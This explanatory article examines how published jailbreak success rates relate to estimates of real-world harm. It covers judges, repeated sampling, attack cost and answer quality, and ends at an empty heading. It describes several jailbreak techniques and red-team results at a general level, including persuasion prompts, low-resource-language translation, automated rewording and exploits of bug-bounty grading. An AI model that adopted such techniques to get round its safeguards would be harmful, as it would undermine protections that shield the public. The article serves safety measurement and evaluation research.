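# From jailbreak success rates to estimates of real-world harm

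## What a jailbreak rate counts and what an estimate of harm requires

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer most requests made in ordinary language. Developers train them to refuse some, such as requests for help with violent crime or with weapons of mass casualties. Developers also use classifiers (programs that screen messages for dangerous content), monitoring, account bans and limits on who may use a model. The training and these other protections make up the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. Researchers usually report how well jailbreaks work as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tries, or of test requests, that a study counts as successful.

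A jailbreak rate describes what a model wrote during a test, so a high rate does not necessarily mean a high level of danger. The harm people suffer also depends on who seeks harmful help intending to use it, what they manage to do with it, and what they could have done without the model.

### A test with a harmless request

GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, tends to decline when a user asks it for an insult. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ordinary persuasion would change that, using one request for an insult and one concerning a drug. The persuasive prompts used wording borrowed from the psychology of influence, such as a remark that most other models had already agreed. The control prompts were similar in length, tone and context but left out the persuasion. Because a model can reply differently to the same words, the researchers ran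 every prompt 1,000 times, for 28,000 runs in all. According to Schneier on Security's *GPT-4o-mini Falls for Psychological Manipulation*, the model complied with the insult request 28.1% of the time with the control prompts and 67.4% with the persuasive ones. Over both requests, the figures were 33.3% and 72.0%.

The attack success rate of 67.4% should be reported alongside the 28.1% of plain requests that produced an insult without any attack. Newer models give in less often. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's rerun of the test on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Persuasion still raised compliance across more than 126,000 conversations, though Knowledge at Wharton reports a markedly weaker effect than in the first study.

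Any test of this kind also needs a judge, which decides whether an answer counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple text-matching rule or a second language model. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe it as a function that takes a response and the original request and returns yes or no. The judge's criterion determines what the percentage means. They imagine a test that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a success, which would produce a rate that could be measured precisely but had no bearing on safety.

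Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 requests in eleven hazard categories to eight open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They sent each request plainly and then again after reworking it with known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the reworked ones. The choice of what to count as a success can change a published rate considerably. In nine of the eleven categories, their judge marks an answer unsafe if it either gives actionable help or treats the hazardous behaviour as acceptable, so an answer can count as a success without containing anything usable. Other studies count requests instead of answers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, score a request as a success if any of several responses to it passes.

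An insult the user asked for hurts nobody, so a rate of 100% on that test would still correspond to no harm. Harm is at least possible in the MLCommons categories, but the rate is calculated the same way. Maple and colleagues themselves distinguish a hazard (a kind of harm) and an attack (a means of inducing the model to contribute to it) from risk, which combines the likelihood of a bad outcome with its severity. The rate measures neither likelihood nor severity.

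### The quantity wanted

An estimate of harm needs a unit and a period, such as dollars lost per year or deaths per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build theirs from four factors:

*expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

"Expected" here means the statistical average over everything that might happen, so a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss counts as a million dollars a year. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same product, but combines the first two factors into one annual volume of attacks and adds up the results for different routes to harm.

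This total is not yet the model's contribution, because people committed fraud and broke into computers long before chatbots existed. The contribution is a difference:

*added harm = the four-factor product with the model − the four-factor product without it*

The subtraction has to cover the whole product, because a model could change any of the factors. It might lead more people to try, let each of them try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or help them target richer victims. In the nine computer-crime scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, all four factors contributed to the estimated increase.

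The phrase "without it" can mean two things. Murray and colleagues, like Anterola and colleagues, compare against a world in which attackers get no real benefit from any AI. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, compare against a world in which one particular assistant is unavailable. These comparisons can give quite different estimates. If a model refuses someone who then gets the same help from a competitor's model (known as displacement), the resulting harm counts towards what AI as a whole has added, but the first model's refusal has prevented none of it. The baseline for a single model's contribution has to be what an attacker could achieve with search engines, other software and other models. The improvement over that baseline is the model's uplift.

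### Where the success rate enters

An attack success rate carries no information about how many people want to commit a crime or how much a victim would lose. It bears on the third factor, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and on only part of that. Let *p₀* be a person's chance of success without the model's help, *p₁* the chance with it, and *q* the chance of getting the help past the safeguards. The overall chance of success is then

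*q × p₁ + (1 − q) × p₀*

and the model has raised it by *q × (p₁ − p₀)*. A jailbreak test gives evidence about *q*. It gives none about the difference in brackets, and where that difference is zero the value of *q* makes no difference.

An invented example shows how poorly a jailbreak rate can predict harm. Suppose that 1,000 people each attempt a certain fraud ten times a year, that 1% of attempts succeed without AI, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The baseline loss is $5 million a year. Jailbreaks succeed against Model A 90% of the time, but its advice is barely better than what a search engine finds. They succeed against Model B only 2% of the time, but its help would make the fraud far more effective. For simplicity, the example uses the jailbreak success rate as *q* and leaves the other three factors unchanged.

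| Invented figures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 90% | 2% |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of success with its help | 1.01% | 41% |
| Overall chance of success | 1.009% | 1.8% |
| Expected annual harm | $5,045,000 | $9,000,000 |
| Added harm | $45,000 | $4,000,000 |

Model A adds less than 1% to the losses, while Model B adds 80%, with a success rate one forty-fifth as high.

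The simplification in the example makes Model B look safer than it is. A test averages over a list of requests, whereas a fraudster needs particular answers and can ask again after a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues show that if each try is independent and has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. At 2% per try, ten tries give about an 18% chance of at least one success, which would raise Model B's added harm to roughly $37 million. Real tries are seldom independent, because some requests are harder than others and people learn from refusals, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

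Researchers who build full risk models treat *q* in different ways. In their computer-crime estimates, Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have complete access to a model's dangerous capabilities, either by getting round the safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. They therefore set *q* to one and estimate only the other quantities. Clymer and colleagues instead measure delay. Skilled testers try to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each answer takes them. This delay adds to the time the harmful project would need anyway, and some people will give up before finishing. On this approach, a jailbreak matters to the extent that it shortens the delay.

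A widely shared jailbreak might encourage people who would otherwise not have tried, which would change the first two factors as well. When Clymer and colleagues simulate the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks practically every harmful request in a domain, they assume that the number of attempts stays the same. This assumption keeps the calculation manageable, but a jailbreak success rate can't show whether it is true.

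### Answers, attempts, acts and added harm

Public discussion often conflates four things that are separate in the product: a harmful answer, an attempt, a completed harmful act, and harm that would not otherwise have occurred.

Researchers who run a jailbreak test obtain harmful answers but do not act on them. An attempt to cause harm is a sustained effort that may involve hundreds of prompts or none. Clymer and colleagues, who consider large-scale harm by lone novices, count an attempt only once a person has spent more than two weeks on it. The number of harmful prompts is therefore a poor guide to the number of attempts, because a thousand prompts could come from one determined person or from a thousand curious users who make no attempt at all.

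To get from an attempt to a completed act, a person has to do everything that happens away from the chatbot. Murray and colleagues break each kind of attack into steps and multiply the chances of success at each step, because the attacker must succeed at every one. With five steps and an 80% chance of success at each, the attacker has a 33% chance of finishing. Good advice on one step does little if the main obstacle is another step, such as obtaining equipment.

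Chen, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Harm*, divide the path to harm into bypassing the safeguards, receiving useful information, carrying out the instructions and the harm itself. They find that existing automated metrics go straight from useful information to harm. They propose weighting the severity of each request by how likely a user is to carry it out, which they infer from the money, skill and equipment required. When they compared four standard test sets with harmful prompts from two large collections of real conversations, the test requests scored on average 1.47 times as high for these requirements. A success rate on such a set is therefore weighted towards acts that few users could complete. The scores are ratings on a short scale, assigned by a language model and then checked by people. They can rank requests by difficulty, but they are not observed frequencies and cannot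 serve as the third factor in the product.

Maple and colleagues treat the content itself as the harm when it is hateful or defamatory, infringes copyright or discloses personal data. A jailbroken answer in these categories is therefore close to being a harm in itself, but someone usually still has to publish or send it, and that person might have been able to write it without the model.

A model can help someone complete a harmful act without adding any harm. If a fraudster drafts letters with a chatbot but would have written equally effective ones by hand, the victims lose the same money either way. Their loss is realized harm, meaning harm that has happened to identifiable people, and the model had a part in it, but subtracting the harm that would have happened without the model leaves zero. Conversely, a model that slightly raises the odds of success across a very large number of attempts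 may add a great deal of harm, even if nobody could identify one victim who would otherwise have been safe.

### Who needs the conversion

Developers have to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Clymer and colleagues observe that companies have testers attack the safeguards in large exercises, but that the results are hard to connect to this decision. Company safety policies mostly rely on thresholds for what a model can do. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that capabilities are only the source of a risk. They point to aviation, where the US regulator requires failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

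Governments have begun to write rules in terms of outcomes. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, require companies to mitigate catastrophic risks. Anterola and colleagues summarize these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A jailbreak success rate alone is not enough to determine whether a model poses such a risk.

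Putting a number on each factor lets specialists see which one they disagree about and which new study would narrow the range most. The numbers are still weak, however. Murray and colleagues note that little data exists on harm that can be linked directly to AI, so their method relies heavily on expert judgement. The companion report on computer crime advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

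## Reading a published attack success rate

To estimate *q*, the chance that someone gets harmful help past a model's safeguards, a risk modeller usually starts from a published attack success rate. The modeller needs to know which requests the researchers sent, to which model and safeguards, how many tries they allowed, what they counted as success, and who or what judged the results. Changing the requests, the number of tries or the judge can move the rate by tens of percentage points for the same model.

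Chouldechova and colleagues compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. A trial in which 65% of patients survived on a new drug and 40% on an old one would not show which drug was better if the researchers had followed the first group for two years and the second for three. Similarly, they argue, an attack success rate estimates the probability that an attack succeeds across a whole population of cases, not only those in the test. A threat model defines that population by specifying which harmful goals attackers have and how common each is, what behaviour counts as success, and the conditions of the attack, such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. The requests in a test are a sample of those goals, and the judge is a stand-in for the success criterion.

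Comparing two attack success rates makes sense only if they estimate comparable probabilities and each test measures its probability accurately. A larger sample can't make up for failing either condition. The same conditions apply when using a rate to estimate harm, so the rate and the estimate must be based on the same threat model.

### The requests and the model

Some test sets include requests that a model has no reason to refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier large comparison of jailbreaks. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Depending on the model, between 31% and 52% of the requests succeeded without any attack. The earlier comparison also reported a success rate above 80% against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on political requests. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that one of the ten requests in that category clearly violated OpenAI's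 policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

A model's name isn't enough to tell readers what the researchers tested. A company that hosts a model can add filters and monitoring, but someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without them. The results from Nguyen and colleagues and from MLCommons discussed below come from open-weight models, so they provide little evidence about *q* for a hosted product with several layers of safeguards. Results also depend on settings, such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing words and how long it reasons before answering.

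### How many tries

If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. After 392 tries, it is 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. The inventors of one attack reported an 89% success rate, against 31% for an established attack on the same model. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack had drawn 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the established one had drawn only one. They also repeated unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model, using settings that made its answers unusually varied. With 50 answers per request, 83% of requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier comparison had scored 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

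The formula also assumes that every request is equally hard. Suppose the average chance of success is 1% per try. If every request has that same chance, 100 tries at each will succeed at least once for 63% of them. If half the requests have a 2% chance and the other half none, that figure falls to 43%. If one request in a hundred always works and the others never do, it stays at 1% however many tries the tester makes. Applying the formula to an average rate overstates the effect of repetition whenever requests differ in difficulty. Tries are also not independent when an attacker learns from refusals, or when a provider notices the repetition and closes the account.

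*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)? (2025)* describes how failure rates generally fall with repeated attempts. For a single request, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially as the number of attempts grows. The average of that chance over many requests shrinks much more slowly, as a power law, because some requests have a very small chance of success on each attempt.

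Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this pattern to make forecasts. They try each request a modest number of times, *n*, estimate how the chances of success vary between requests, and predict what would happen after a larger number, *N*:

*share still failing after N tries = share still failing after n tries × (n/N)^α*

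The exponent α is small when many requests are highly resistant. Suppose that 40% of requests still fail after 100 tries and that α is 0.4. About 16% would still fail after 1,000 tries, whereas almost none would if all the requests were equally hard. When Feng and colleagues predicted 1,000-try rates from 100 tries, their average error was 1.66 percentage points according to the paper's abstract and 1.25 according to its introduction, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on single tries but overtook it by the fifteenth.

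### What counted as success, and who judged

Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording, 100 times each. When they checked only for the absence of listed refusal phrases, all 50 requests (100%) counted as successes. The success rate was 80% with a trained classifier and 50% with a stricter judge, a larger language model that scored whether an answer was specific and convincing as well as whether it refused. One author read the answers and put the rate at about 42%.

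The 100% means that every request produced at least one answer without a listed refusal phrase, but some of those answers were incoherent. Repetition still had a real effect, since the same model had scored 0% under all three automated judges with one answer per request. The 42% is informal and based on one person's own criteria, and the researchers had not checked the stricter judge against independent labels. The model was also small and old, so the gaps between the judges are more informative than any of the rates.

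The gap was even larger for one attack, which scored 96.0% under phrase matching and 2.7% under the stricter judge across three models. One of those models merely restated the request in 31 of 50 final answers. The judges also can't be ranked simply from lenient to strict, because a different attack scored zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the supposedly stricter judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of such errors when each request gets one answer:

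*expected measured rate = share of real successes caught × true rate + share of failures wrongly passed × (1 − true rate)*

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, the judge counts 76% of successful attacks and 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured rate is 46%. On the second, it counts 90% and 30% as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. The first system looks considerably safer only because the judge misses more of the successful attacks on it and wrongly counts fewer of the failed ones.

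A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless answers as harmful, and its errors are independent, it has a 63% chance of mislabeling at least one of 100 harmless answers. A model that never gave a harmful answer could then appear to fail on most requests if each was tried 100 times. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, point out that a judge built on a language model may also label the same answer harmful in one run and benign in the next. They propose counting a success only when several independent evaluations all find harm. That removes flukes, but an attacker may need only one useful answer, so the resulting score can understate what a persistent person could obtain.

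### The MLCommons results by hazard

The share of unsafe answers in the MLCommons benchmark rose from 11.08% to 18.65% overall, but the change varied widely by hazard. Maple and colleagues report the results below, with differences calculated before rounding.

| Hazard | Change under attack (points) | Unsafe without attack (%) | Unsafe under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56 | 16.67 |
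| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65 | 17.85 |
| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85 | 20.45 |
| Sex-related crimes | +9.58 | 7.29 | 16.87 |
| Child sexual exploitation | +9.57 | 5.21 | 14.78 |
| Intellectual property | +8.60 | 14.06 | 22.66 |
| Defamation | +8.29 | 11.46 | 19.74 |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71 | 21.79 |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71 | 20.60 |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06 | 16.05 |
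| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31 | 17.67 |

The two hazards that models refused most reliably, violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, show the largest increases. Maple and colleagues suggest that these hazards had the most refusal behaviour to bypass. But the figures without an attack are based on few answers. Each of the eight models received 24 requests per hazard, so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three of 192 answers.

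For sexual content, the rate of unsafe answers was lower under attack than without one. Three of the eight models also gave fewer unsafe answers under attack when all hazards were combined. A model may detect the jailbreak and refuse, or it may fail to parse the altered request. The judge may also fail to parse an oddly formatted answer. Maple and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart. The drop for sexual content could also be due to chance. Even if the 192 answers were fully independent, the standard error of the unattacked rate would be about 2.9 percentage points, which is larger than the drop.

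The judge adds further uncertainty. On a set of 859 answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If those error rates held throughout the benchmark, the formula above would give a measured rate of at least 37.9%, even for a model that never produced anything unsafe. The measured rate under attack was about half that, so the judge must have behaved differently on the labelled set, and readers cannot use its published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues caution against treating the absolute rates as precise. They consider the judge stable enough to compare models, although its errors may vary from model to model.

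### One configuration or many

The 18.65% is also an average over eleven attacks. Two attack families averaged 35.7% and 32.8%, while four others fell between 12.0% and 14.9%. Even a single attack usually has adjustable settings, and papers often report results only for the settings that worked best.

Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of one attack on 100 requests. Against the small open-weight model Mistral-7B, the best setting succeeded on 81% of requests and the average setting on about 16%, but every request succeeded under at least one setting. The headline figure of 81% was about five times the average, yet it left out 19 requests on which an attacker could have succeeded by changing the settings. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of requests and the average setting on under 3%, while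 43% of requests succeeded under at least one setting.

One proposal is for researchers to publish the attack success rate for every setting tested, along with two summary measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure is the gap between the highest and average rates, divided by the highest rate. It is 0 when all settings work equally well and approaches 1 when only one of many works. For Mistral-7B it was 0.80. Union Coverage is the share of requests that succeed under at least one setting.

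The average depends on which settings the researchers chose to include, and an informed attacker would not pick among them at random. Union Coverage over 36 settings tries each request 36 times, so part of the increase may come from repetition. A fair comparison would run the best setting 36 times on each request.

### From a small test to the volume of real use

A test may contain a few hundred requests, whereas a popular model receives billions of queries a day, so an answer too rare to appear in the test could still appear in use. If each of a million queries independently has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%.

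Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict rare harmful outputs before a model is released. Most of them work at Anthropic, and they tested the method on the company's Claude models. They measured the probability that each query would produce a specified harmful output, instead of recording whether it succeeded. A query that a model nearly always refuses may still have a small probability of working, and most of the risk lies in the few queries with the highest probabilities.

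The method takes the negative logarithm twice of each of the ten highest probabilities in the test. The resulting values fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. Extending the line forecasts the highest probability to expect in a much larger set of queries. This is similar to estimating the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river records.

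Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and used small samples to forecast results for larger ones. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were within that range. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence.

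A factor of ten is a wide margin for a risk estimate, though it may be enough to warn a developer that a failure is likely. The experiments extended at most a thousandfold beyond the test sample, far short of billions of queries. They also assumed that queries in use would resemble those in the test and that attackers would not adjust their wording to the model's replies. In most of the experiments, the harmful output was one exact sentence, which is easy to measure but leaves out other wordings and gives little indication of whether the answer would be useful.

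### Cost as an alternative measure

Safeguards can also be described by how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat them. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, tested leading hosted models this way in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports how much it cost to find a universal jailbreak, which it defines as one that succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and explosive weapons, plus computer attacks.

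The researchers assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak components, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They first tested every combination on eight requests in each domain. Combinations that succeeded on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that again succeeded on at least half went on to the full set of 72. The average cost is the money spent on a model during the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. A separate estimate assumes an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, drops the weak ones early, tests the promising ones about a hundred times and stops at the first reliable one. It also corrects for near-duplicates.

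| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert choices | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost per jailbreak found | $58 | $278 | none found | none found |
| One-at-a-time estimate, biology | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| One-at-a-time estimate, other domains | $102–$206 | $307–$581 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

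The dollar figures are less exact than they look. If the 1,000 combinations are treated as independent draws, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly $46 to $74 for Grok 4.5 and $180 to $440 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The choice of estimation method changes the figures more than sampling error does. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard (2026)*, gives a cost of $24 for Grok 4.5 in the computer-attack domain, but the one-at-a-time estimate is $206, and it rises to $954 for an attacker who skips the early screening. The order of the models stayed the same under every variation that Timm and colleagues tried.

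The $14,200 figure is a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random combinations yield no success, the true success rate is probably below about 3 in 1,000, and the researchers convert that limit into a minimum expected cost. The bound is the same wherever they found no successful attack, so it can't be used to rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol. It also applies only to the same kind of search. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which can work better against strong safeguards but cost more to run.

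Their judge was far less prone to false alarms than the one MLCommons used. Checked against 600 human-labelled answers, it counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach a measured 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67% on average, below 75%. The judge's errors may therefore partly explain why no universal biology jailbreaks were found for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure found ten for the older Grok 4.3.

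The costs cover the model's usage fees for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, but not the time and skill needed to build those tools. They also do not show how many people intent on harm would pay them. Timm and colleagues checked that answers were specific and relevant, but not that they were correct.

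## Judging whether a jailbroken answer is any use

An answer can get past a model's safeguards, satisfy a judge and still be of no use to the person who asked for it. It may be vague, wrong, or partly wrong in ways the user can't detect. In the formula for what a model adds, *q × (p₁ − p₀)*, the quality of the answer affects *p₁*, the chance of success with the model's help. Bad advice could push *p₁* below *p₀* if it leads someone into a mistake they would not have made alone.

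*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) used a set of 330 answers that GPT-4o mini gave under eight attacks. None was a refusal, yet human labellers had counted only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks. Other researchers had built the set to test judges on difficult cases, so 22% is not a typical rate. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates out irrelevant answers and incoherent ones. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) describes many apparent jailbreaks as hallucinations, in which the model made up the content.

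### Scoring answers for detail

In 2023, researchers reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. They printed the beginning of an answer that appeared to explain how to make a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, repeated the experiment and read the answers to the end. The answers told the user to plan the device, gather materials, assemble them and test the result, but contained no usable information about explosives.

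Souly and colleagues then built StrongREJECT, which consists of 313 forbidden requests and a judge. The judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is. Each rating runs from 1 to 5 and is rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

*score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2*

Empty answers score close to zero, like refusals. Because the formula averages the ratings for specificity and convincingness, a very specific answer that is not at all convincing still scores 0.5.

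Five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers. On average, a judge that only looked for refusal phrases scored the answers 0.484 higher than the labellers did, while StrongREJECT scored them 0.012 higher. Souly and colleagues also ran 37 jailbreaks against three models. No jailbreak averaged more than 0.74 on any model, and most scored far lower. Someone who used the best jailbreak for each request would have averaged at least 0.95, although taking the highest of 37 scores also favours answers that the judge overrated.

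A low score may mean the model refused or answered badly. To separate these, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which refusals should not matter. They sent the jailbroken requests to Dolphin, an open-weight model whose developers had removed its safety training. They also gave GPT-4o 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with the jailbreaks applied. In both experiments, the attacks best at preventing refusals tended to produce worse answers. The Dolphin result depends on the StrongREJECT judge, but the MMLU result does not, because the exam has an answer key.

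### Convincing answers and correct ones

The StrongREJECT judge rates whether an answer is convincing without looking anything up, and is instructed to choose the higher score when in doubt. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested it on 154 answers from models that had deceived the user instead of refusing. The answers were meant to look harmful but contain deliberate errors, and StrongREJECT counted 95.5% of them as successful jailbreaks. Wu and colleagues did not confirm that every answer was wrong, so some of those verdicts may have been right.

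Wu and colleagues' own method, SEAV, splits an answer into steps, checks each against web sources and then checks whether the steps are in a workable order. It still passed 42.2% of the deceptive answers. The order check made a large difference when they rearranged the steps in 137 harmless how-to guides so that at least one step came before something it depended on. Of the guides each method had originally passed, StrongREJECT then rejected 1.5% and SEAV rejected 61.0%. SEAV also rejected between 22.1% and 51.0% of the sampled answers that three public test sets had labelled as successes. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since a web search can't confirm every correct step.

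Mu's comparison seems to show the opposite. StrongREJECT came second of six judges, agreeing with human labels on 89.5% of answers in one set and 93.0% in another. The two results are compatible if the human labellers also judged largely by how an answer read. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that even a human grader needs considerable expertise to tell whether a bomb design is any good.

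### The jailbreak tax

Nikolić and colleagues got round this problem by using harmless questions with known answers and making models refuse them. They instructed some models to decline all questions on biology or mathematics, and trained others to do so. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to be about subjects such as bombs, which set off the model's existing safety training. They then applied eight kinds of jailbreak and marked the answers:

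*jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / normal accuracy*

"Normal accuracy" is the model's accuracy before the researchers made it refuse. Accuracy after the jailbreak covers only the questions the model answered, so the tax measures the quality of answers separately from how often the attack works.

The largest tax was 92%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, normally solved 93.9% of a set of grade-school maths problems. An automated attack called PAIR, which rewords the request, reduced its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. Other attacks, including retraining the model to answer, barely reduced its accuracy. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, two attacks obtained answers more than 99% of the time, and the largest tax from any attack was 26%. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relationship between an attack's success rate and its tax, so a risk modeller can't apply one standard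 discount to published success rates.

On multiple-choice questions, the tax can understate how much ability a model has lost. Llama 3.1 70B normally answered 79.2% of the biology questions correctly. If a jailbreak made it lose all of its relevant knowledge, it would still get 25% right by guessing among the four options, so the tax would be 68% rather than 100%.

PAIR was also one of the attacks that Souly and colleagues singled out as effective. The two tests may measure different things. A reworded request can still draw a detailed and convincing answer on the general subject, but changing one number in a maths problem changes the correct answer. The loss of maths accuracy under PAIR may therefore be a poor guide to how much PAIR worsens answers to open-ended requests.

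### Whether the model knows how to commit the crime

A jailbreak that doesn't make the model less capable gives the user everything the model knows, which may not be much. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have working knowledge of crimes or only produce text that a judge finds alarming. They used manuals and underground forums to write questions about drugs, weapons and financial fraud, then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen models those questions without using jailbreaks.

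In open-ended answers, the models produced between 17% and 28% of the expected key terms. On true-or-false questions they scored between 62% and 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Yan and colleagues also asked each multiple-choice question three times with the options in a different order. The models were right all three times on 41% to 62% of questions, depending on the model and settings. They were right at least once on 82% to 84%, which Yan and colleagues interpret as considerable latent knowledge, but three independent guesses among four options would include a right answer 58% of the time. A user who did not know the answer also could not tell which attempt to believe.

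The models did better at planning. Another language model graded their answers to 150 harmless tasks that were similar in structure to harmful ones, and gave them about 0.85 out of 1 for completeness and 0.7 for logic.

Yan and colleagues also tested judges on 100 answers in which they had replaced all the real facts with false ones but kept the menacing tone. They combined five published judging methods, not including StrongREJECT, with four models. In 15 of the 20 combinations, the judge still flagged more than half of the answers as successful jailbreaks.

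The knowledge scores are less reliable than the findings about judges. The answer keys came from the same underground material, and Yan and colleagues describe much of the available information on crime as outdated or contaminated with misinformation. A model could therefore lose marks for contradicting an inaccurate manual. The models tested are also old now, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models know.

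### Grading against a helpful-only model

Harmful requests rarely come with an answer key, but a developer can compare a jailbroken answer with one from a helpful-only model, a version without safeguards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this to test a set of classifiers protecting Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A helpful-only model answered ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the researchers used a model to turn its answers into a list of key points for each question. A grading model then awarded marks for each point that appeared in a jailbroken answer and compared the total with the average for helpful-only answers. If that average was eight marks, a jailbroken answer needed four to reach the half-detail threshold.

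Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the system and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten questions. About 183 actively took part. None of their 113 reports gave at least half the detail of the helpful-only answers on every question, although nine did so on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required detail similar to that of the helpful-only answers, no report succeeded on more than five questions. In a later experiment with different classifiers, they required at least a quarter of the topics in the helpful-only answers, including at least two harmful topics.

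The most successful participants mainly exploited the marking. Some obtained very long answers, which picked up marks for their length. Others reworded the question until it was nearly innocent, and the reply still contained some of the listed points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many fairly high-scoring answers were much less helpful than the helpful-only ones. They also sent a sample of the participants' prompts to a helpful-only model, which has no safeguards to overcome, and only about 16% of its answers reached half the usual detail. They attribute this to the rewording, which had changed the questions.

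Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty separating ordinary scientific knowledge from information that would help someone act when marking answers. Their marking also measures how closely an answer resembles those of a helpful-only model, so if that model consistently makes the same mistake, the mistake may end up on the list of key points and answers may gain marks for repeating it. An answer with half the key points may lack the one the whole procedure depends on. The percentages also can't be compared across models, because half the detail from a strong model may be more useful than all the detail from a weak one.

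### Re-tests on newer models

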